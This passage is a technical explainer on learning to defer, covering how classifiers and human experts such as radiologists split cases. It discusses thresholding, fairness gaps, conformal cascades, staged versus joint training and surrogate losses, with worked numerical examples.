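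To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a margin, which is the confidence if the answer is right and the negative of the confidence if it is wrong. Their confidence scale starts at 0 for an even guess between two answers. With a cutoff of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88, the classifier keeps right answers with margins above 1 and wrong answers with margins below −1. They prove that for symmetric margin distributions that meet a mild condition, as bell curves do, raising the cutoff always improves accuracy on the kept cases if accuracy starts above 50%, and always reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%.

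Suppose 90% of patients belong to a common group whose margins follow a bell curve with mean 1, and 10% to a rare group with mean −0.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is 1:

| | Common group | Rare group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no deferral | 84.1% | 30.9% | 78.8% |
| Share of cases kept | 52.3% | 37.5% | 50.8% |
| Accuracy on kept cases | 95.6% | 17.8% | 89.9% |
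| System accuracy if the expert is right on 95% of both groups | 95.3% | 66.0% | 92.4% |

On the cases the classifier keeps, the gap between the groups grows from 53 percentage points to 78. But a hospital that looked only at the average would see an 11-point improvement.

In the last row, which goes beyond what Jones and colleagues measured, the gap in system accuracy shrinks to 29 points because the rare group has more of its cases deferred and a good expert corrects most of them. Measuring only the kept cases can therefore exaggerate the harm of deferral. But 31% of all the rare group's cases are confident errors that never reach the expert, compared with 2% of the common group's.

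Even where thresholding helps every group, it tends to help the worst-off group least. Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a benchmark that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this benchmark for the worst-off group. Matching the benchmark is hard because the classifier has to be unsure more often in the group where it makes more errors. If the error rate is 35% in the worst-off group and 5% for everyone else, the share of cases close to an even guess must be at least seven times as large in the worst-off group.

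The researchers removed much of the problem by training new classifiers to minimise the loss of whichever group was doing worst. This brought the groups' accuracies closer together before any deferral. Raising the cutoff then improved accuracy in the worst-off group on all five datasets, at about the benchmark's rate. The method requires a group label for each training case, which a hospital may not have recorded.

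### The hate-speech test

A comparison rule takes the expert into account, but that doesn't guarantee fairer results. Mozannar and Sontag tested one on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. A language model estimated whether each tweet was in African-American English. The researchers measured the gap in false positive rates, which is how much more often the system wrongly flagged harmless tweets in that dialect than other harmless tweets.

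The simulated expert gave the correct label with probability 0.9 for both kinds of tweet, and otherwise guessed. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for the expert alone, but 0.449 for the system that combined them with a comparison rule. Accuracy rose from 88.3% for the classifier to 93.2% for the system, so checking only accuracy would have missed the wider gap.

A classifier and an expert can be more unequal together than either is alone, because deferral can help one group much more than the other. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 45 of 100 harmless tweets in African-American English and 22 of 100 others, a gap of 0.23. If it is confident about the 45 and unsure about the 22, the rule defers only the 22, and an expert who is right 90% of the time wrongly flags about two of them. The gap grows to 0.43, although no tweet in African-American English is treated worse. The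 published gaps do not show which group's rate changed, so it is unclear whether this happened in the experiment.

Better estimates would not have closed the gap. A rule that used the simulated expert's true accuracy for each dialect still had a gap of 0.32, and the system Mozannar and Sontag trained with their own method had one of 0.294. All these rules are designed for accuracy, which does not depend on whose tweets are misclassified.

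When the expert was instead less accurate on tweets in other dialects, the expert's own gap rose to 0.084, but the comparison rule's gap surprisingly fell to 0.151, lower than the classifier's. Accuracy also fell, to 90.6%, so the rule's gap may have narrowed partly because it made more errors on tweets in other dialects. The experts were simulated and a model guessed the dialect labels, so the exact figures are weak evidence about any real moderation team, but the results do show that auditing the classifier and the expert separately is not enough.

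### A cutoff with a guarantee

A hospital may not need scores that mean what they say. It may only want to know that the classifier will misread at most, say, 2.5% of the films it keeps. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, show how to find a cutoff with such a guarantee, using held-out films with known diagnoses:

1. Sort the held-out films by confidence and try a cutoff in the middle.
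2. Count the films above the cutoff, n, and the classifier's errors among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper bound b on the true error rate.
4. If b is below the target, try a lower cutoff, which keeps more films. Otherwise try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

The bound is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k

The left-hand side is the probability that a classifier with true error rate b would make k errors or fewer on n films. If δ is 0.05, then b is an error rate so high that a result this good would occur only 5% of the time.

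Trying several cutoffs gives luck several chances. If 20 bad cutoffs each had a 10% chance of looking acceptable, and the chances were independent, at least one would pass 88% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of tries. With 1,000 held-out films the search takes ten, so each try uses 0.005 instead of 0.05. Here is how three cutoffs might turn out:

| Films kept | Errors | Observed error | Bound for one cutoff fixed in advance | Bound with ten tries |
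|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 20 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 1.2% | 1.8% |

If the target is 2.5%, a hospital that chose the middle cutoff in advance could keep 600 films. A hospital that searched for a cutoff cannot certify the middle one, so of these three it has to use the one that keeps 400. More held-out films would narrow the difference.

The calculation uses only the order of the confidence scores, not their values, so the guarantee holds even if the classifier is overconfident or its scores are useless. Useless scores may, however, leave few films to keep or a bound far from the target.

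Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with δ set at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, with a target error of 1%, the classifier kept 78.6% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, with a target of 2%, it kept only 23%, so almost four in five images would go to the expert.

### Guarantees for cascades

Recent methods extend this idea to chains of language models. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) uses conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. It asks a small model each multiple-choice question 16 times and scores each option by how rarely the model chose it. The set contains every option that scores at or below a cutoff, which is chosen using held-out questions so that the set includes the true answer at least, say, 90% of the time. If the set for a new question contains exactly one option, the system accepts it.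 Otherwise, it passes the question to a larger model.

Suppose the model chose A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. The scores are 0.375 for A, 0.75 for B, and 0.94 for C and D. With a cutoff of 0.5, only A qualifies, so the system answers A. With a cutoff of 0.8, both A and B qualify, so the system passes the question on.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all questions, not the accuracy of the accepted answers. For a chain of two models, it limits the share of all questions that receive an accepted wrong answer to 20%, twice the permitted 10%. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, illustrate the difference with a model that accepts 10 questions out of 100 and gets two of them wrong. The error rate is 2% over all questions but 20% among accepted answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound limits the error rate among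 accepted answers, which is the one that matters to a person relying on an accepted answer.

In tests with models from the Llama family, the sets left out the true answer on 13.0% of questions from a medical benchmark and 12.4% from a science one. Both rates were above the 10% target but within the 20% limit. On two of the hardest benchmarks, the small model's answers never qualified, so every question went to the larger model. Deferring every question makes the guarantee easy to meet, but it doesn't reduce use of the larger model.

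Sun and colleagues split the permitted error among the models in a chain, then check each model against its share on data not used to choose the cutoffs. If any model fails the check, the system switches to a fallback chosen in advance. The check also shows which model failed. In their main comparison, however, the limit allowed errors on 45% of all questions, which is far too loose for most uses.

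In *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems*, Hou, Park and colleagues (2025) send questions from a small model to a larger one and then to a human expert. They choose the cutoffs with statistical tests that account for the number of combinations tried. This guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the system's error rate stays below a limit. They point out that picking the cutoffs that look best on held-out data gives no such guarantee. But they define the correct answer as the expert's judgement, so a question deferred to the expert can never count as an error.

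If the radiologist can also make mistakes, a hospital could instead apply the binomial bound to all the system's errors, including the radiologist's. The hospital would then need the radiologist's readings of the held-out films, which the comparison rule also requires.

### A certified cutoff can still be a poor choice

A low error rate on the kept cases can conflict with high system accuracy. In the example with three groups, suppose the hospital requires an error rate below 10% on the films the classifier keeps. A threshold rule can meet this requirement by keeping only the clear films. The most accurate system keeps only the blurred films, and the classifier is wrong on 45% of them, so that system would not meet the requirement.

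A bound on the average error rate also does not protect each group. In the bell-curve example, the classifier is wrong on 10.1% of all the cases it keeps, so with enough data a hospital could certify an error rate below 11%. But in the rare group, the classifier is wrong on 82% of the cases it keeps. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not protect subgroups, and recommend calibrating separately for each group where the stakes are high. This divides the held-out data into smaller samples, which makes every bound looser.

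All of these guarantees also require later cases to resemble the held-out ones. Suppose the hospital that certified a cutoff with one error in 400 films now gets a tenth of its above-cutoff films from a new scanner, and the classifier misreads 30% of those. The error rate on kept films rises to about 3.2%, above the 2.5% target. The confidence scores don't show the increase, and the radiologists never see the kept films, so the hospital would find out only by having someone read a fresh sample of them.

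## What is lost by training the classifier before the deferral rule?

A hospital's system could perform poorly even with perfectly accurate scores for both its classifier and its radiologists, because the classifier may have learned to read the wrong films. The usual procedure first trains the classifier to be as accurate as possible on all cases, then fits the deferral rule. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, calls this staged learning. Joint learning trains the classifier and the deferral rule at once to minimise the errors of the whole system.

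Staged training can lose accuracy because a classifier with limited capacity can learn only fairly simple patterns, and ordinary training uses that capacity on every case, including those the expert will handle anyway. For the same reason, the most accurate classifier is not always the best one to pair with an expert.

Suppose a hospital has 600 films of adults and 400 of children, and a classifier so simple that it can learn to read only one kind. It is right on 95% of the films of the kind it learns and 50% of the others. The radiologist is right on every adult film and on 60% of the children's films.

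| | Trained to be accurate alone | Trained for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on adult films | 95% | 50% |
| Classifier on children's films | 50% | 95% |
| Classifier alone, all films | 77% | 68% |
| Films the comparison rule defers | All | Adult |
| System accuracy | 84% | 98% |

With the first classifier, the comparison rule correctly defers both kinds of film to the radiologist, who reads both better, so the classifier contributes nothing. No deferral rule could reach more than 84% with this classifier, because a rule only determines who answers and doesn't change the classifier's answers.

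A richer classifier that was right on 95% of both kinds would also reach 98%, without joint training. This is why the problem disappears in theory that assumes the classifier has unlimited capacity.

### Two groups and one straight line

Mozannar and Sontag use points on a plane to illustrate the problem. Each point belongs to one of two categories and to one of two groups, a red majority and a blue minority. The classifier and the deferral rule can each divide the plane with only one straight line.

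In the blue group, a straight line separates the categories about as well as any boundary could. The red group has two clusters. In one, a complicated curve separates the categories, while in the other they overlap so much that a point's position doesn't reveal its category. The expert classifies every red point correctly, by recognising the curve in the first cluster and using outside information in the second.

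A straight line can also separate the red group from the blue one. The best system therefore defers every red point and uses the classifier's line to divide the blue ones. Its only errors come from the slight overlap of the blue categories, so it does as well as a system of unlimited capacity. But a classifier trained on all the points fits its line to reduce errors in both groups, and it will probably fail to separate the categories in either.

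Limited capacity is only one reason to defer in this example. A classifier that could draw curves might still need a lot of data to find the right curve in the first red cluster. In the second cluster, no amount of capacity or data would help, because the classifier lacks the expert's information.

Okati and colleagues prove a general condition under which staged training is suboptimal. When ordinary training finishes, any small change to the classifier that reduces the loss on some cases increases it equally on the others. If a small change would still reduce the total loss on the deferred cases, the opposite change would therefore reduce it on the kept cases. Once the expert takes the deferred cases, making this opposite change improves the system.

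Their numerical example has 72 points and a model that can adjust only the steepness of one S-shaped curve. The true values follow a gentle curve in two of four intervals and a steep one in the other two. Human predictions are noisier where the true curve is gentle. The average squared errors were:

| Model | Deferral rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone | None | 0.0053 |
| Trained alone | Best for this model | 0.0020 |
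| Trained with deferral | Best for this model | 0.0009 |
| Trained with deferral | Best for the model trained alone | 0.0031 |

If the model followed the gentle curve perfectly and people handled the other two intervals, the expected loss would be 0.00075, so training with deferral came close to the ideal. However, the last row shows that the specialised model did worse than the ordinary one when used with the wrong deferral rule. A hospital whose radiologists change may therefore have to retrain a specialised classifier, while an ordinary one would need only a new rule.

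### The simulation with random populations

Mozannar and Sontag also measured the loss from staged training on 200 artificial populations. Each had two groups of random relative size, with ten measurements per case and two equally common categories. The measurements followed bell curves with random means and variances for each group and category. They used 1,000 cases for training and 1,000 for testing. The simulated expert applied the best rule for one of the groups to every case, so it had no particular skill in the other.

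The classifier and the deferral rule were each limited to a linear boundary in the ten-dimensional space. Joint training was on average 6.39 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 3.71 to 9.06) than the comparison rule, which used two separately trained linear models. It was also about as accurate as a system that was given the group of each training case and whose classifier trained only on the group the expert couldn't read. Joint training was 0.22 points more accurate than that system, with an interval from −1.71 to 2.15.

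This advantage depended on a weight called α in Mozannar and Sontag's loss function. On training cases that the expert gets wrong, the loss function rewards the model for naming the correct category. On cases that the expert gets right, it rewards deferring, and it also rewards naming the correct category, with that second reward weighted by α. The researchers tried α values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and joint training did better than the comparison rule only when α was 0.

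Training the two parts together was therefore not enough. The gain came when the classifier no longer had to fit cases that the expert could handle. Mozannar and Sontag explain that a linear model is too limited to fit all the categories and also adapt to the expert. Their proof that the loss leads to the Bayes-optimal system assumes α = 1 and unrestricted functions, so it does not cover this case.

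Setting α to 0 leaves the classifier with less training data. If the radiologist is right on 95% of 1,000 training films, the classifier learns its categories from only the other 50. If no radiologist is available, it may also perform badly on the kinds of films the radiologist would have read correctly. The researchers designed these populations to resemble their two-group example, so 6.39 points is evidence that the loss can be large, not an estimate of its usual size.

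### How large can the gap be?

Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, give bounds on the difference in system error between staged and joint training. The bounds depend on capacity. They assume two categories and unlimited data, so that each method finds the best solution it can. Staged training picks the classifier with the fewest errors overall and then the best deferral rule for that classifier, while joint training picks the best pair.

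They measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points for which a class of models can produce every possible labelling. There are eight ways to assign two labels to the three corners of a triangle, and a straight line can produce all eight. Straight lines can't do this for any set of four points, so their VC dimension on a plane is 3. In ten dimensions, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of 11.

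Write d(H) for the VC dimension of the class of classifiers and d(R) for that of the deferral rules. Theorem 1 of Charusaie and colleagues is

1/(d(H) + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d(R)/d(H)

where Δ is a worst-case gap. If d(H) is 1,000 and d(R) is 10, Δ lies between about 0.001 and 0.01, or between one and ten extra errors per 1,000 cases.

Four films at the corners of a square show where the lower bound comes from. Suppose opposite corners have the same diagnosis, and the corners represent 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of patients. A straight line can classify any three corners correctly but never all four. Staged training misclassifies the 24% corner because that produces the fewest errors. If the radiologist is also wrong there, no deferral rule can bring the system's error rate below 24%. Joint training can misclassify the 26% corner instead. If the radiologist is right there, the rule defers that corner and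 the system makes no errors. As the four shares become equal, the gap between the two error rates approaches one quarter, which is 1/(3 + 1).

Δ is the gap for the pair of model classes most favourable to staged training, among all pairs with the given capacities, under the population and expert that are worst for that pair. The lower bound therefore applies to every pair of classes, since even the most favourable one has a gap that large for some population and expert. The upper bound applies only to the most favourable pair.

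Charusaie and colleagues prove the upper bound using classes unlike ordinary classifiers, in which each function gives "yes" on at most a fixed number of points and "no" everywhere else. A different class with the same capacity can do much worse. Suppose a classifier can memorise any answers for 999 particular films but has to give one answer to all the others, so its VC dimension is 1,000. Suppose also that none of the 999 films turns up, that 51% of patients are ill, that the radiologist calls everyone ill, and that a simple rule can tell the films of ill patients from those of healthy ones. Staged training sets the single answer to "ill", and the system is wrong on the 49% who are healthy. Joint training sets it to "healthy" and defers the ill patients, so the system makes no errors. The gap is 0.49, far above 0.01, so a hospital can't take d(R)/d(H) as a guarantee for its own network.

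The theorem does support the claim that the unavoidable part of the worst case shrinks as classifiers become richer. Charusaie and colleagues saw the same trend in a test on small photographs, where the advantage of joint training fell as they enlarged the classifier.

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, found a similar pattern with real human answers. Their loss combines errors with a penalty for consulting a person. In classifying galaxies, joint training reduced the loss by an average of 38.9% for networks with one layer and about 9% for networks with two. In detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes, the average reduction was 4.5% with one layer and close to zero for the largest network. When missed cancers counted double, joint training reduced the largest network's loss by 1.7%, presumably because the type of error then mattered more.

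In the cancer task, joint training also shifted the classifier's errors toward images the pathologists judged well. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region with 10% of the images. Joint training cut the classifier's error rate there from 29% to zero, and raised it in a region where the pathologists were almost perfect. The overall loss fell by only 2%, and with 127 images some of the differences could be due to chance.

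### The difficulty of finding the best pair

The theorem compares the best results of each method, but joint training may not find its best result. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, study the case where some straight-line classifier and straight-line rule together make no errors at all. Without deferral, finding a line that separates two categories perfectly is easy for a computer. With deferral, they prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a pair whose error is even slightly below one half, unless NP = RP. (NP and RP are two classes of computational problem, and most researchers believe that they differ.)

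The proof uses an expert who calls every patient healthy. The system then diagnoses an illness only if the classifier labels the film "ill" and the rule doesn't send it to the expert. Finding a classifier and rule that together make no errors means finding two straight cuts that place all the ill patients, and no healthy ones, on the correct side of both. Other researchers had already proved that finding two such cuts is hard.

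This result concerns the worst case, and many real problems may be easier. But Mozannar and colleagues also built an artificial dataset on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule can together make no errors, and every earlier method they tried, including confidence-based and joint training methods, failed to find a good pair. An exact search works, but only on problems of moderate size. Staged training avoids the search over pairs by solving two ordinary classification problems, for which good tools exist.

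Joint training can also weaken the classifier when each consultation has a cost. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), earlier researchers found that including this cost in two popular joint losses flattens the probabilities the classifier learns, so it more easily confuses the right category with another. The effect grows with the number of categories. Remedies include fitting the deferral rule after training the classifier and changing the joint loss.

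### Using data without expert answers

The strongest practical argument for staged training is that it can use more data. A hospital may have 100,000 films with confirmed diagnoses but only 1,000 that a particular radiologist has also read. Staged training can fit the classifier on all 100,000 and the deferral rule on the 1,000. Joint training, in its basic form, needs both the diagnosis and the radiologist's reading for every film, so it can use only the 1,000.

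Proposition 1 of Charusaie and colleagues gives an upper bound on the error of each method. Both bounds include a term for the difficulty of learning the classifier, which typically shrinks with the square root of the number of films. For this hospital, staged training would make that term a tenth as large. Extra diagnoses don't reduce the terms for learning the deferral rule, which depend on the 1,000 films in either case. Halving the error that either bound allows would take roughly four times as many readings by the radiologist.

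The proposition assumes that the class of classifiers contains the best possible one, so staged training loses nothing through limited capacity. The result therefore doesn't show which method works better when capacity and data are both limited. It also compares upper bounds on the errors, not the errors themselves. In the paper's photograph experiment, however, staged training did better than joint training when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data. It even beat a joint method that had first trained its classifier on the photographs the expert hadn't labelled.

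The data problem is worse with several experts. Alves, Leitão and Jesus (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, study fraud detection by teams of nine simulated analysts. They argue that such methods aren't used in practice because they need human predictions on every training case. Their own method needs only one analyst's decision per case to learn how likely each analyst is to be wrong.

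When some of the expert's answers are missing, joint training can recover some of the lost accuracy by estimating whether the expert would have been wrong. Mozannar and Sontag trained a model to predict this, used it to fill in the gaps, and then trained the classifier and deferral rule together on all the data. Predicting the expert's errors is enough because their loss depends only on whether the expert is right, not on which answer the expert gives. In a test with human labels on small photographs, this method was more accurate than the comparison rule.

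Charusaie and colleagues go further with an algorithm that chooses which cases the expert should label. It keeps every candidate model of the expert's errors that fits the answers so far, and asks the expert only about cases on which those candidates disagree. Halving the target error then adds a roughly fixed number of questions instead of quadrupling the total. The proof assumes that one of the candidates predicts the expert's errors perfectly and that some classifier and deferral rule together make no errors. Neither assumption is likely to hold for a radiologist, who may misread one of two films that look the same.

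### Large pretrained models

Many classifiers now start from a large network that someone else has trained on a huge dataset. Soen and colleagues point out that retraining such a model can be prohibitively expensive, and a hospital that rents a model over the internet may be unable to change it. In these cases, staged training is the only option. A separate deferral rule can also adapt to a different radiologist or a new limit on consultations without changes to the classifier.

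The network's capacity is a second reason to expect little harm. If a large network can already fit both the cases it will keep and the cases it will defer, it gains little from neglecting the deferred ones. The hospital still needs to defer some cases, because a larger network still isn't given the patient's history, but it may not need to consider the radiologist while training the network. This argument extrapolates from a worst-case theorem and experiments on much smaller networks.

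It also fails to cover the common practice of freezing a pretrained network and training only a final linear layer, which saves computation and data. Mozannar and colleagues note that this practice makes the theory of linear classifiers relevant again. Suppose the frozen network summarises each film in 768 numbers, and that both the classifier and the deferral rule are linear functions of them. Each then has a VC dimension of 769. The lower bound on the worst-case gap is only about 0.0013, but the upper bound is 1, which excludes no possible gap. The size of the frozen network doesn't change these bounds. Staged training can still lose accuracy if the linear layer has to compromise between groups of patients.

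Limited data can have the same effect. Wilder and colleagues observe that, to prevent overfitting, engineers restrict a model's capacity when they have few training cases, so a model that could in principle learn everything may not do so in practice.

A compromise is to keep the expert fixed and fine-tune the classifier to work with it. *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models* (Wang, Augenstein and colleagues, 2024) does this for a small language model that passes difficult questions to a larger one. During fine-tuning, the method ignores each token (a fragment of text) that both models predict wrongly, so the small model uses no capacity learning it. On a set of language-understanding tasks, this made the pair about two percentage points more accurate for the same computation, without clearly weakening the small model on its own.

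With α set to 0, Mozannar and Sontag's classifier is not trained to predict the correct category on cases that the expert gets right. Wang and colleagues instead continue to train the small model on tokens that only the large model predicts correctly, so it remains a generalist. This prevents it from specialising fully in the large model's weaknesses, but also makes it less likely to fail if the deferral rule changes.

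## What do principled surrogate losses guarantee?

The system loss is poorly suited to training a classifier and a deferral rule together because it counts errors. A slight change to one of the network's weights usually leaves every film with the same diagnosis and the same reader, so the count stays the same and its gradient is zero. Occasionally a film crosses a boundary and the count jumps, which also gives the training procedure no direction to follow.

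Trying every possibility rarely gets round this. Mozannar and colleagues proved that finding a good pair of straight lines is computationally hard, whether or not a perfect pair exists. Their exact search gives each training film two yes-or-no variables, which record whether the system defers it and whether the classifier misreads it. An optimisation program then looks for the two lines that produce the fewest system errors. It can also cap the deferral rate or force equal error rates across groups of patients. But 1,000 films need 2,000 of these variables, and the search becomes slow on large datasets.

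Most researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function of the model's scores that stands in for the error count. Training an ordinary classifier on log-loss does the same. A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to few system errors, and theorists have defined three guarantees that it does.

### Three guarantees

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it over all possible functions also minimizes the system loss. With unlimited data and no limit on what the model can learn, training then reaches the Bayes-optimal system. The definition doesn't cover real models, which are always limited. It also doesn't bound how quickly the system loss approaches its minimum as the surrogate loss does, so a surrogate loss very near its minimum may still come with a high error rate.

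Realizable consistency applies to the class of models that the engineer actually uses. If some classifier and rule in that class make no errors at all, minimising the surrogate within the class must find such a pair. The guarantee disappears as soon as the best pair makes one error in a thousand, as it surely would in radiology. The drop can be steep. Mozannar and Sontag cite a result from ordinary classification with straight lines, where a convex surrogate can lead to an arbitrarily high error rate if the best line makes any errors. (A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to its lowest value.)

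An H-consistency bound puts a number on the relationship. Let h stand for the classifier and rule together, H for the class they come from, E(h) for an average loss and E*(H) for the lowest average loss in the class. The bound has the form

E_def(h) − E\*_def(H) + M_def(H) ≤ Γ(E_sur(h) − E\*_sur(H) + M_sur(H))

where "def" marks the system loss, "sur" marks the surrogate, and Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. A typical Γ(t) is √(2t). If the bracket on the right is 0.02, the left-hand side can be as large as 0.2, or 20 extra errors per 100 films. To get it down to 0.05, the bracket has to shrink to 0.00125.

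M, the minimizability gap, is the lowest average loss that any single model in the class can reach, minus the average loss if one could pick the best model separately for each film. Linear models and common neural networks can produce any scores for a given film, so picking a model for each film is as good as having no restriction on the model. For these classes, adding the gap lets the bound compare the system with the Bayes-optimal one instead of the best in its class. The bound then limits how far the system falls short, based on how far its surrogate loss is above the lowest that any model could reach.

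This guarantee is strong for a rich network that can get near that minimum. For a simple model that can't, the right-hand side of the bound stays large, so the learned system can be poor even if the class contains a perfect one. An H-consistency bound always implies Bayes-consistency. In ordinary classification it also implies realizable consistency, but *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) shows that it does not in deferral.

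### Where the simple rules stand

The threshold rule is Bayes-consistent for Chow's problem, in which every deferral carries the same penalty, but it has none of the three guarantees when the expert's accuracy varies.

Even for Chow's problem, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argued in 2016 that thresholding is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. Mao (2025) reviews their argument in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*. Their argument is consistent with the result that ranking by expected error is optimal for a mediocre classifier, because that result uses the true chance that the classifier is wrong, while a limited classifier's own score may rank films differently. A different classifier might also suit the rejection cost better.

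The comparison rule has more theoretical support than some papers suggest. In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) test two confidence-based baselines, which they credit to Raghu and colleagues and to Bansal and colleagues, and say that both lack theoretical guarantees. Mozannar and Sontag, however, call the comparison rule consistent.

It even has a bound for imperfect estimates. Suppose the estimate of the classifier's accuracy on a film is off by at most 0.03 and the estimate of the radiologist's accuracy by at most 0.04. The rule can pick the wrong reader only if their true accuracies are within 0.07 of each other, so the mistake costs at most 0.07. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove a general version that also allows for the classifier naming the wrong category. With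 a consultation cost of c, the system's loss exceeds the Bayes-optimal loss by at most

(1 + c) · (average total error in the category probabilities) + 2 · (average error in the expert's estimated error rate)

Training on log-loss keeps these errors small. For a yes-or-no question, the mean squared error of an estimated probability is at most half the excess log-loss, so an excess of 0.0002 means a typical error of at most 0.01. The square roots in the bounds come from this relationship.

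The comparison rule is not realizable-consistent, because its classifier is trained without regard to the expert. In the example with films at the four corners of a square, some pair of straight lines would give every patient the right diagnosis, yet staged training leaves 24% of patients misdiagnosed.

### Deferral as an extra category

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more category. With K diagnoses, the network outputs K + 1 scores. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which gives shares s₁ to s_K for the diagnoses and s_d for deferral. The system defers if s_d is the largest share and otherwise names the diagnosis with the largest share.

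The derivation starts from what each option would cost on a training film. Naming the true diagnosis costs 0 and naming any other costs 1. Deferring costs 0 if the radiologist is right and 1 if not. Each option then gets a weight equal to the highest cost minus its own cost. The true diagnosis has weight 1, the wrong ones have weight 0, and deferral has weight 1 only when the radiologist is right. Multiplying each weight by the negative logarithm of that option's share gives

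L_CE = −log s_y − 1[m = y] · log s_d

where y is the true diagnosis and 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. When the radiologist is wrong, this is ordinary log-loss.

To find the minimum, write q(x) for the expert's chance of being right on film x and average the loss over all films that look like it:

−Σ P(k | x) · log s_k − q(x) · log s_d

The weights add up to 1 + q(x), since the probabilities of the diagnoses add up to 1. A sum of this form is lowest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so the best shares are

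s_k = P(k | x) / (1 + q(x)) and s_d = q(x) / (1 + q(x))

Suppose the most likely diagnosis has a probability of 0.7 and the radiologist is right 90% of the time. The diagnosis gets 0.7/1.9, or 0.368, and deferral gets 0.9/1.9, or 0.474, so the system defers. Dividing both numbers by 1.9 doesn't change which is larger. Minimizing the surrogate's expected loss therefore always gives the Bayes-optimal decision, so the surrogate is Bayes-consistent. It is also convex in the scores and has an H-consistency bound.

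### Repairing the estimate of the expert

The formula s_d / (1 − s_d) converts the best value of s_d back into the expert's accuracy, which is 0.9 in the example. But training doesn't keep s_d below 0.5, and above 0.5 the formula returns a probability greater than 1. The formula also magnifies small errors near 0.5. Raising s_d from 0.45 to 0.50 raises the estimated accuracy from 0.82 to 1.00.

Verma and Nalisnick show that this happens in practice. They used CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The formula gave an expert accuracy above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. After they capped those values at 1, the calibration error was still 7.58%.

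An impossible estimate can still lead to the right decision, because the system only picks the largest share. But the error matters if the hospital wants to subtract the price of a consultation or tell a doctor how reliable the radiologist's answer will be.

Verma and Nalisnick's alternative, the one-vs-all loss, splits the problem into K + 1 yes-or-no questions, each with its own score and log-loss. K of the questions are whether the film shows a particular diagnosis, and the last is whether the expert will be right. When the loss is minimized, the outputs are the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.9 in the example, and the system picks the larger. The loss is still Bayes-consistent, and it reduced the calibration error to 3.01%. In a test on skin lesions with a simulated expert who also knew details such as the patient's age, a system trained with this loss predicted the expert's errors much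 more accurately.

The drawback is that the probabilities for the diagnoses no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may perform poorly when data is scarce or some categories are very rare.

The comparison rule uses its second model to answer the last of the yes-or-no questions. Both methods estimate the same probabilities and compare them in the same way, but one-vs-all training uses one network for all the questions and treats each diagnosis separately.

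### Underfitting when consultations cost something

Narasimhan and colleagues explain why joint losses flatten the classifier's probabilities when each consultation carries a fixed penalty c. Deferring then incurs a penalty of c if the radiologist is right and 1 + c if not. Because the highest possible penalty is now 1 + c, the simplest version of the cross-entropy surrogate gives every wrong diagnosis a weight of c instead of 0. The network can then lower its loss by giving some probability to diagnoses that are certainly wrong.

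Take an input whose category is certain and on which the expert is never right. The best share for the true category is (1 + c) / (1 + Kc), and for each wrong one it is c / (1 + Kc). If c is 0.1, the shares are as follows:

| Number of categories | True category | Each wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.009 |

The true category always ranks first, so the surrogate remains Bayes-consistent. But with 100 categories its lead is only 0.09, and a network trained on limited data can easily rank another category above it. On CIFAR-100, Narasimhan and colleagues found that a small network's accuracy fell as they raised c, even on its training images. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula calculates the highest cost separately for each case, which removes the problem when the expert is right but not when the expert is wrong. The one-vs-all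 loss has the same problem when extended to include c.

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two repairs, both of which train the classifier without a penalty for consulting the expert. One of them then defers when the expert's estimated accuracy exceeds the classifier's confidence by more than the penalty c, which is the comparison rule with a margin. A single training run works for every value of c. To get the estimates, they use a hybrid loss that combines softmax for the categories with a separate binary term for the expert. This loss avoids the cross-entropy surrogate's inflated estimates and keeps the category probabilities adding up to 1.

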